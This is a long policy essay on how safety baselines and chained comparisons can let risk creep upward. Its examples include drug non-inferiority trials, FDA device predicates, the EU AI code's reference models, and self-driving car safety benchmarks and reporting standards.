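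Two lung cancer drugs, docetaxel and pemetrexed, show how the choice of statistical method affects the permitted increase in risk. In an earlier trial, patients on a placebo died at 1.78 times the rate of patients on docetaxel, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 2.86. If pemetrexed must keep at least half of docetaxel's benefit, one standard method permits a death rate about 20% higher than docetaxel's. A more cautious method, which starts from the low end of the interval, permits a rate about 6% higher.

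If regulators kept the 20% margin and always compared each new drug with the one before it, the third new drug could have 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times docetaxel's death rate, almost as bad as a placebo. A rule that each drug must keep half of its predecessor's benefit would prevent the benefit from reaching zero, but after three drugs only an eighth of docetaxel's benefit might be left.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran simulations to find out when biocreep occurs. Each began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials with 500 patients in each group. They varied how good the new drugs tended to be, how they chose the comparison drug, and whether a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. They ran each combination 1,000 times. Biocreep was rare unless a drug's effect changed between trials.

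In one version of that exception, the share of patients whom any of the drugs could help fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. The old drug therefore did less good than its earlier results suggested, so matching it was weaker evidence that a new drug worked. The equivalent in AI would be a reference model whose good safety record came from easier requests than people make now.

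The finding that biocreep is rare is less reassuring than it sounds. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted only series that ended with the approval of an ineffective or harmful drug, so they left out series that lost much of the original benefit but not all of it. Their simulated approval rule also estimated each drug's benefit over a placebo by adding up the results back to the first trial, and it usually allowed for the growing uncertainty. A developer that compares each model only with the last one doesn't add up the changes since the first model or allow for the uncertainty in that total.

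Real trials have further weaknesses. *Through the looking glass* notes that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check on whether it could have detected a difference. Running a trial badly can make two drugs look alike, which will usually cause a trial meant to show that one is better to fail, but may allow a non-inferiority trial to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if just 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Over four trials of inferior drugs, that would raise the chance of accepting at least one from about 10% to around 30%.

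Researchers may also choose wide margins because narrow ones require very large trials. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concluded that the margins don't protect against an average loss of benefit. This finding is about the margins, so it doesn't establish that treatments have become worse.

Two remedies have close equivalents in AI testing. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the older drug's original placebo trials instead of only on its latest comparison with another drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes how to find the shortest course of treatment that works by testing all the candidate lengths in one trial, instead of shortening the course step by step and comparing each length with the last.

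### Updates to medical AI

AI software can go through such a chain much faster than drugs can, because a company can update it every month. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules for automatically approving updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software correctly identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of these measures and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

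In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Every update therefore improved one measure and stayed within the margin. But each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so eight updates would lower each by 5 points.

A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently let small increases in risk add up. Rules that compared each update with every version approved so far kept the decline in safety under control. If a new version may be at most 10% riskier than the safest earlier one, its risk can never exceed 1.1 times the starting risk, however many updates there are.

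Comparing every update with the original version also failed in a second simulation, where the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the software had improved, the original was so easy to match that this rule performed about as badly as approving everything. Comparing each update only with the last version worked best here, partly because that rule used a less demanding statistical test than the rules that used all the earlier versions. So comparing with the last version works when most of a company's proposals are improvements, but fails when they slowly get worse.

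Feng and colleagues proved their guarantees assuming that the patients and the data stay the same over time. They note that if the ranking of versions keeps changing because the patients change, it becomes hard even to define a wrong approval.

### From a drug test to a cancer test

The United States has decades of experience with such chains in medical devices. Most new moderate-risk devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device, and so on. Researchers call the gradual change along such a chain predicate creep.

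*Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that tested for illegal drugs. In 2005 the kit served as the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and in 2008 that software served as the predicate for a test that identifies where a cancer started. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database.

These family trees can be large. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, which meant examining 771 links between 477 devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that predicate creep has been identified as one cause of well-known device failures, including those of surgical meshes and metal-on-metal hip implants.

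AI devices follow the same route. Of the 950 that the FDA had authorised by June 2024, 97% went through 510(k), according to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 AI devices that help doctors read medical images. All 25 of those that help with diagnosis descend from just two devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. Some of the links are surprising:

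| New device detects | Its predicate detects |
|---|---|
| Breast lesions | Bone fractures |
| Coronary artery disease | Breast lesions |
| A collapsed lung | Bone fractures |

The breast device in the first row then became the most popular predicate for later breast software. But creep wasn't universal. Youssef and colleagues found no mismatches of function among the 67 devices that sort urgent scans from less urgent ones, all of which go back to a single ancestor.

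*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) covers a wider range of devices, cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had a first-generation ancestor that didn't use AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology.

These studies show that devices can end up very different from their ancestors, but they don't measure whether the newer ones are less safe. The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is less reassuring because manufacturers have rarely tested whether these devices improve patients' health. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that manufacturers had done so for only three of 1,357 AI devices on the American market.

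In the 10% example, a regulator can at least calculate the worst case by multiplying the increases. The chains don't allow this because "equivalent" has no unit, so nobody can calculate how far a breast scanner is from a fracture detector.

### A French rule that can tighten

The French railway principle GAMAB also compares new systems with existing ones, but it is designed to prevent a decline in safety. French regulations for metros, trams and local railways now use a slightly different name, GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". A 2003 decree introduced the requirement, according to an early guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for such transport. STRMTG's current guide, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), quotes the present wording from a 2017 decree, which requires the overall safety of a new or modified system to be at least equivalent to the existing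 level, or to that of comparable systems, taking into account progress in technical standards and operating experience.

The principle permits no increase in risk, so "at least equivalent" carries over from one system to the next. Several rules in the guide also raise the standard. The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and recent systems are preferred to old ones. Equivalence to an unsatisfactory system doesn't justify opening a new one. Even with a good reference, the applicant must list every difference between the standards that applied to it and those in force now, and correct or justify each one. If better standards cut the risk by 5% with each new system, the system after eight steps would have to carry 34% less risk than the first, whereas a permitted increase of 5% at each step could leave it with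 48% more.

"Globally" means that applicants can offset some weaknesses with strengths elsewhere, but the guide limits these offsets. Applicants may not count the lives saved when passengers switch from cars to trams, because that would inevitably lower the safety of future transport systems. They also may not offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. This rule would block some gradual declines in safety like the one in Feng and colleagues' simulation, where a gain on one measure repeatedly hid a larger loss on another.

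The ratchet is looser than it appears, because it tightens only if technical standards improve and because an applicant doesn't have to choose the safest existing system as its reference.

STRMTG also can't rely on accident counts, because two years without an accident are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to 1.5 accidents a year. It therefore considers a purely numerical demonstration inadequate for a whole transport system and relies more on engineering knowledge. An applicant that argues by comparison must show that it has identified every difference between the new system and the reference.

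An AI developer can't do this for two models that it trained separately, because nobody can tell from either model's design what it will do. The developer has to rely on tests instead, and because test results are noisy, it has to allow the tolerance that the rule was meant to exclude.

### The EU code's reference models

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer gets some exemptions if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" on a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons. The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

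A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code was published, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment, its developer has judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
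- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then present no materially different way for the harm to happen. Its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. Developers must leave a safety margin wide enough for uncertainty, so a noisy test should make it harder for the new model to qualify.

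If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer can skip having independent outsiders evaluate it for that risk, and needn't give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.

These conditions don't clearly prevent a chain of comparisons. Suppose outsiders have evaluated model A, and model B then qualifies by comparison with A and skips outside evaluation. The company still assesses B, judges its risks acceptable and reports to the AI Office. B now appears to meet the conditions for a reference model, so the company can compare model C with B, and later D with C. The code doesn't require a reference model to have had an outside evaluation, and it doesn't limit the sum of the minor increases. If each model scored one point higher than the last on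 a test of dangerous abilities, the tenth model after A would score ten points higher than A without any outsider having evaluated the models in between.

The AI Office could object that B never completed the "full" assessment because it skipped part of it. But the code grants that exemption, so the wording supports either reading. The first model in the chain may not have gone through the code's assessment at all, since a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without it.

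Other parts of the code limit how far a chain can go. Every model, exempt or not, must pass an acceptance test that doesn't depend on its predecessor. For the main risks, the developer defines tiers of dangerous ability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Enough small increases would eventually move a model into the next tier. But the developer defines the tiers, and small increases within a tier may attract little attention.

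The requirement on test scores also excludes most major releases, because a new flagship model is usually much more capable than the last and so can't count as similarly safe. The exemptions therefore mainly help smaller or cheaper models. The developer must justify each comparison in its report, which would let the AI Office trace a chain of comparisons back to its start.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete the steps that model skipped. In a chain where C relies on B and B relies on A, B might not lose its status until six months after A did, so the deadline for C could fall a year after the original problem came to light.

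## Fixed, updated or absolute standards

A regulator who has traced a chain of comparisons back to its start still has to decide which standard the newest system must meet. There are at least four options. The regulator can compare the system with a baseline fixed at a past date, with current practice, or with the best available alternative, or can set an absolute limit on harm.

### Four standards for one car

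American roads supply the first two baselines. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, give a rate of 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that a new self-driving car causes 1.0 death per 100 million miles, while people who drive the same model themselves, with its automatic emergency braking, cause 0.9:

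| Standard | Deaths allowed | Verdict on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: American drivers in 1976 | 3.35 per 100 million miles | Passes, 70% safer |
| Updated: American drivers in 2024 | 1.20 per 100 million miles | Passes, 17% safer |
| Best alternative: people driving the same model | 0.9 per 100 million miles | Fails, 11% more deadly |
| Absolute limit | 100 a year in total | Passes at 5 billion miles a year (50 deaths), fails at 50 billion (500 deaths) |

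The car may eventually fail the second test. Between 1976 and 2024, the American death rate fell by an average of 2.1% a year. If it keeps falling at that pace, the rate for human drivers will reach 1.0 in about 2033, and from then on the car will fail even though it hasn't changed. It will still be 70% safer than the drivers of 1976, which is a reason not to fix a baseline too far in the past.

Current practice can also get worse. Scanlon et al. (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective ADS Crash Rate Analysis*, note that more people died on American roads in 2021 than in any year since 2005, despite better safety equipment. If the death rate per mile rises, a standard tied to it becomes easier for machines to meet because people are driving worse. The French GAMAB principle partly avoids this problem by requiring applicants to take account of technical progress as well.

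The third row is an example of what *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls a risk subsidy. A manufacturer adds emergency brakes, then a computer driver that causes fewer deaths than the brakes prevent. The combination still compares well with an average car without such brakes. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off, though still much less often than the American fleet as a whole.

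But the best alternative is the right comparison only if people would use it. If the self-driving car is used as a taxi, and its passengers would otherwise drive older cars with a death rate of 1.20, rejecting it leads to more deaths even though a safer option exists.

### Does delay cost lives?

People who want a comparison to decide whether to deploy a system usually argue that human driving already kills people, that the new system would kill fewer, and that delay therefore leads to more deaths.

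Nobody disputes the first premise. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues count 39,345 deaths on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day. The second premise is well supported for Waymo's injury crashes, but its cars haven't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Besides these two premises, the conclusion requires that the system replace the dangerous activity instead of adding to it. The number of deaths that a delay would cause depends on how much the system would replace. If a fleet with an 80% lower death rate took over 1% of American driving, a year's delay would mean about 315 more deaths. If it took over 0.01%, the figure would be about three. The conclusion also requires that waiting bring no benefit large enough to make up for those deaths, such as a much better car.

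Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* contrasts two views. A neurosurgeon compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well that researchers end the trial early, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. A writer of a book on autonomous vehicles objects that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. Several of Schneier's readers replied that trials do work roughly like this, since what matters is whether more patients die with the new drug than without it. The objection is stronger if it is about consent, because patients agree to join a trial, whereas a pedestrian who crosses in front of a self-driving car hasn't agreed to take part in one.

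### RAND's model of early release

The best-known attempt to calculate the harm from delaying self-driving cars is a model from RAND, an American research organisation, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). The user chooses how fast traffic grows, how quickly self-driving cars spread and improve, whether they make people travel more, whether old ones can be upgraded, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without self-driving cars. Users can compare the results of different assumptions, but the model doesn't predict which assumptions will come true.

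RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | – |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

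Kalra and Groves ran 500 such futures, comparing a policy that admits cars once they are 10% safer with policies that wait for 75% or 90%. According to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over the short term and in all conditions over the long term. The summary of RAND's *The Enemy of Good* adds that waiting saved nearly as many lives only when cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Kalra's spouse co-founded and was president of the robotics company Nuro, and had earlier worked as an engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND states that neither the spouse nor those companies influenced the report.

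A simplified version shows where the saved lives come from. Assume that human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, that the cars' share of traffic grows in a straight line to 80%, and that their safety advantage grows in a straight line from 10% to 90% over the first 15 years. The lives saved each year are then

40,000 × share of miles × safety advantage

By 2070, the lives saved add up to about 840,000 with early release and 430,000 with late release, a ratio close to RAND's. Only about 7% of the early-release total comes before 2035. Cars that are 10% safer save few lives themselves, and nearly all the benefit comes from having excellent cars in wide use sooner.

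This calculation assumes that human driving never gets safer. If the human death rate kept falling by 2.1% a year, early release would save about 370,000 lives and late release about 160,000. The difference would be about 210,000 lives, compared with about 410,000 if human driving didn't improve. A car with a tenth of the 2020 human death rate would also be only 85% safer than human drivers in 2040, so a rule requiring cars to be 90% safer than human drivers at the time would keep it off the road.

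The assumption about learning looks weaker now than it did in 2017. RAND expected large safety gains to be difficult before widespread use, yet Waymo reached its 82% reduction in injury crashes after driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. It no longer seems far-fetched that a small fleet could become 90% safer within about six years and that the better cars would then spread as fast as RAND assumed. Under those conditions, waiting does as well as early release in the simplified version with constant human driving.

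### If early crashes destroy public trust

Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after a crash by even a relatively safe car could stop the whole industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Suppose releasing self-driving cars too early might end their use for good. In the simplified version, postponing everything by five years means about 140,000 more deaths, or 17% of the lives that self-driving would save without the delay. The delay would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of permanent failure greater than 17%. A 20-year delay would lose about half of those lives, so it would have to remove a risk of more than roughly 50%. A short delay is therefore easier to justify than a long one, but nobody knows how likely a permanent backlash is.

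Past experience suggests that trust can fall quickly and recover. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and attributes the rise partly to fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Americans seemed to be warming to the technology, although many still didn't want to give up the wheel completely. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found 73% of Britons uneasy about driverless cars, making them the most wary of the eight nationalities.

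### How much safer people want the cars to be

A self-driving car that regulators allow can save lives only if people use it. Shariff and colleagues asked 873 Americans how much safer than the average human a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer. If those people did all their travelling in such cars, their crashes would fall by 10%, but total crashes would fall by only about 1%.

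This may be partly because people compare the car with themselves. In the same survey, the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of Americans. The second result is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because only half of drivers can be safer than the median, while most can be safer than the mean if a few dangerous drivers cause many of the crashes.

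This belief weakens the usual argument for self-driving cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) argues that "safer than the average human driver" fails to persuade because most people don't identify with the average. It also cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer from other people's driving mistakes, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames this illusory belief for slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

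Correcting people's inflated view of their own driving may not make them much less demanding of self-driving cars, however. In an experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. Those participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't change detectably. Across the experiment, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

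Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, used a less direct method. They showed people in South Korea and China a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. One group judged risks from human driving and another judged the same risks from self-driving cars. The researchers then calculated how much smaller a risk from self-driving had to be for the same share of people to accept it:

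| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 times smaller | 3.5 times smaller |
| Injury | 4.0 times smaller | 2.4 times smaller |
| Death | 5.5 times smaller | 4.7 times smaller |

Liu and colleagues summarise the results for deaths by saying that people want cars to be four to five times as safe, with 75% to 80% fewer deaths. In a follow-up, one group of Koreans rated an ordinary taxi and another rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The two groups were about equally willing to accept the risk, but the self-driving taxi made people more uneasy. None of the samples was representative, and most people in the follow-up were young. Liu and colleagues warn that people often misjudge very small numbers.

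The Chinese data came from an earlier study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the study proposed calling self-driving cars unacceptable if they are less safe than human drivers, tolerable if they are four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable if they are a hundred times as safe, or about as safe as trains and airliners.

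British respondents appear easier to satisfy, though they answered a different question. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey of 1,000 people that used the legal benchmark of a careful and competent driver. The share who would use an automated vehicle was 3.7% if it was slightly less safe than that driver, 36.8% if it was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer and about 75% if it was much safer. But respondents may have imagined quite different drivers. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied the benchmark for the Department for Transport, report that it lacks a clear definition and that people don't understand it well.

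People also misjudge how dangerous the roads are now. In Suraci's survey, the average estimate of the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023 was 11,402, but the real number was 29,711. To someone with that estimate, a technology that reduced the number to 10,000 would seem to prevent 12% of these casualties, when it would really prevent 66%.

Surveys can help predict whether people will ride in a car, but they don't settle whether a regulator should allow it. Someone who refuses to ride may still be safer if others do, because they share the road with those riders. People's answers about a car they have never tried may also differ from what they do once it is available.

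### Measuring a difference without knowing the total

Another argument for comparison is that, while crashes are visible, many AI systems make decisions that nobody can easily judge right or wrong. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for assessing such systems by how they differ from the process they would replace. They compare several kinds of risk, including safety, fairness and privacy, and give four reasons why the correct answer may be missing. It may be unknowable, as when a court detains someone and nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. It may also take years to emerge, cost too much to establish, or exist in records that an organisation won't share.

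Their main example is an organisation in which two people score every application and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model. Suppose, to simplify, that each reviewer either accepts or rejects, and that the model and the person it would replace disagree on 60 of 1,000 applications. If experts examine those 60 and side with the model on 40, the model makes 20 fewer mistakes than the person per 1,000 applications. The experts don't need to examine the other 940, because the model and the person are either both right or both wrong on those.

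The method misses mistakes that both reviewers make on those 940 applications. If both are wrong on 300 of them, the model makes 320 mistakes in total and the person 340. The comparison correctly favours the model, but the organisation doesn't learn that the model gets nearly a third of its decisions wrong.

MARIA is designed to need even fewer expert checks. It uses measures that a computer can calculate, such as whether a system gives the same answer to a reworded question, its scores on standard tests, and its results in contests like trying to persuade another system. One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict, evaluators must call the two incomparable. This rule is suitably cautious, but the measures are weak evidence of safety. For example, a reviewer that gives every application three out of five is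 useless, even though it is perfectly consistent. The published case study also covers only the first two of the framework's four phases.

### The case for absolute limits

MARIA is based on the assumption that the existing process carries an acceptable risk, which is sometimes false. About half of the Koreans surveyed by Liu and colleagues would accept one death per 100,000 people a year from human driving, but the real rate was 8.5. In China, the real rate was about 90 times what half of respondents would accept. People evidently tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need to get around. Still, a machine that only matched human drivers would leave the death rate at a level that most of these respondents consider unacceptable.

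Total deaths can also fall while some people face greater harm. Koopman and Widen quote an example in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The cars save 900 lives overall, yet the public may not accept them. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user face a greater risk. This standard is still relative, but the cars have to meet it for each group separately.

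Widespread use is a reason to limit total harm as well as the rate. In the first example, deaths rose from 50 to 500 when the fleet drove ten times as far. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies. If ten companies each stayed just under a limit of 100 deaths, together they could cause almost 1,000, so a regulator would have to divide one limit among them.

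But an absolute limit can increase deaths when it blocks a system that would replace something more dangerous. At the 2024 rate, American drivers would cause 600 deaths over the 50 billion miles in which the self-driving fleet causes 500. A limit of 100 deaths would prohibit this fleet, even though it prevents 100 deaths a year. Absolute limits work best where rejecting a system doesn't leave people exposed to a greater danger.

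Some possible AI catastrophes fit that description. There is no human rate of losing control of a powerful AI system. If the baseline *b* is zero, the rate ratio a/b is undefined, and the difference between system and baseline is the system's own risk. A company can make a marginal-risk argument by comparing its model with a competitor's, but it then takes the competitor's danger as given. Even with cars, some failures have no close human equivalent. Koopman and Widen note that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes, whereas human drivers don't all develop the same fault at once.

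### Putting a number on catastrophe

An absolute limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who speak for themselves and not for the whole institute. The three want AI companies to estimate the total risk they impose on society and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefits. The estimate should include the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect it or can't control it.

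Collman and colleagues reviewed five company policies, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none specified how much remaining risk was acceptable or how the company would estimate it. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that ignorance doesn't show that a risk is small, and that the company should have argued that the probability of catastrophe was below some stated figure. Anthropic's policy now requires an estimate of absolute risk, but the rating it published in September 2026 was "low" rather than a number.

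The obvious objection is that such numbers would be guesses. Collman and colleagues answer that a company should state how uncertain its estimate is, so that others can criticise the estimate and the company can update it. They add that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. Critics can fairly respond that engineers understand spacecraft much better than AI developers understand their systems.

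Caputo and colleagues take a middle position. They favour numerical estimates where good evidence exists, as in cybersecurity, which has established methods and systems for reporting incidents. They consider the error bars unacceptably large for some other risks, and note that the severity of losing control of an AI is hard to estimate. For such risks, they propose that companies describe representative scenarios and define risk levels by how much of each scenario has come true.

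A risk isn't acceptable just because its estimate is very uncertain. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and experts think the true chance is 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. If they consider all three equally likely, the average is about 1 in 300, or 34 times the limit. If they give the worst case a probability of 0.1% and split the rest equally, the average is about 1 in 17,000 and the system passes. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the probability they give the worst case, which no existing test can establish. A company that releases the system has already made that judgement, even if it publishes no number.

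## How to define, fix and report a baseline

Whichever standard a regulator chooses, the baseline should fit the decision it will inform. For example, a company that wants to replace its chatbot should compare the new one with the old one, while a hospital that wants to replace a nurses' phone line with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with nurses who have their usual tools.

Stating the decision makes the question more precise. In *RAVE checklist*, a set of recommendations for studies of driverless cars, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) consider the question of whether a system is safer than human drivers too broad, because it doesn't specify which harm or which drivers. They prefer to ask, for example, whether a system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area.

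### Describing the people in a human baseline

Once an evaluator has chosen a comparator, others need enough detail to measure it again, which human baselines often lack. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They used a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, which they based on research on measurement and AI testing. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure reliably how far models and people differ, although developers often call their models "super-human".

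A separate audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on tests for AI models that work with images. Fifty-two of the reports have no human baseline. Of the 49 that do, 47 give a score, but only one states a time limit for the people taking the test, and only one gives the screen resolution. Someone who can study a picture for five minutes will notice details that someone with ten seconds and a small screen will miss, so a human score means little without these conditions.

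*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should report about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- their results, with a reason if the summary measure is neither the average nor the measure used for the model
- the test conditions, including which resources people could use
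- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- if there is no human baseline, why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and what the developer used instead, such as older models' scores or expert judgement

The result can depend on which summary of the experts' scores serves as the baseline. If experts average 60% on a test and the best of them scores 85%, a model that scores 75% beats the average expert but not the best one. Researchers should report participants' everyday use of AI and how the study kept them from using chatbots during the test.

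Developers don't yet meet this standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' reports from spring 2025 against it and finds noticeable gaps. Reports across the industry were weak at giving example questions and at describing elicitation (the prompts, tools and repeated attempts testers use to get the best out of a model). Poor descriptions of elicitation also affect comparisons between models, because a new model tested with better prompts than the old one will seem to have improved more than it has.

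### Fixing the choices in advance

Four comparators, three definitions of harm, three units of exposure and two usage mixes give 72 possible claims about the same system. A company that calculates all of them and publishes only the most flattering can mislead people without publishing a false number. Evaluators should therefore publish a plan for their main comparison, including the baseline year and the usage mix, before they see any results. If they later find a mistake in the plan, they can correct it and report the results under both the original and corrected plans.

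Companies should also fix the data collection period in advance. Suppose a company checks its data at five regular intervals as they accumulate, and stops as soon as it finds a statistically significant difference. Even if the system is exactly as safe as its comparator, the chance of finding a difference at some point is about 14%, instead of the usual 5%.

In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo recommend that researchers publish baselines in advance and justify the period they report on. Waymo has followed the first recommendation for fatal crashes by publishing human rates. It plans to compare its own rate with them once its calculations show that it has driven far enough to detect a difference.

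### The RAVE checklist

RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024, and its 15 authors work for self-driving companies, insurers, universities and research institutes. They divide 15 recommendations into 43 items. Researchers should follow the 28 "required" items wherever they apply and the data allow it, while the other 15 are optional. These are the main ones:

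| Part of the study | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the data | Deal with different crash-reporting rules; use the same units for both sides | Deal with differences in where, when and how the vehicles drive |
| Handling doubt | Minimise bias and, where necessary, make cautious assumptions; discuss the main uncertainties | Show how other assumptions would change the result |
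| Describing the data | Give sources, dates and driving locations; state whether a human supervised | Identify the driverless systems; show how the two sets of data differ |
| Describing the method | Give enough detail for others to repeat it | – |
| Drawing conclusions | Answer the stated question; justify any step from minor crashes to severe ones | Give rates as crashes per mile |

A cautious assumption here is one that makes the driverless car look worse. In their study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues treated a Waymo crash as police-reported if police involvement was marked "yes" or "unknown" in the federal crash report. They also tested the effect of leaving out crashes in which the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. These made up 48% of Waymo's crashes, so excluding them would cut its overall crash rate almost in half.

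Even an outcome that seems objective can be biased. Tow trucks often remove driverless cars after light impacts because a sensor is damaged, whereas a person could have driven an ordinary car home. Comparing crashes that ended in a tow would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Scanlon and colleagues also warn that a reduction in minor crashes doesn't imply the same reduction in deaths, because the causes can differ.

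The checklist's greatest weakness is that it makes correcting for driving conditions optional. A study could meet every required item and still compare a fleet that drives in quiet suburbs with all drivers in the county. It would have to discuss this bias, but it could leave the headline figure uncorrected. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing crashes by miles is better than counting them, but that the comparison also depends on geography, operating conditions and how researchers construct the baseline.

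Research that follows the checklist still needs independent review. Waymo designed its research to comply with the checklist and published its own assessment of how well it complied, and four of the people who wrote the checklist work at Waymo. The company says the checklist is now becoming an international standard.

### Why rates should be harms per mile

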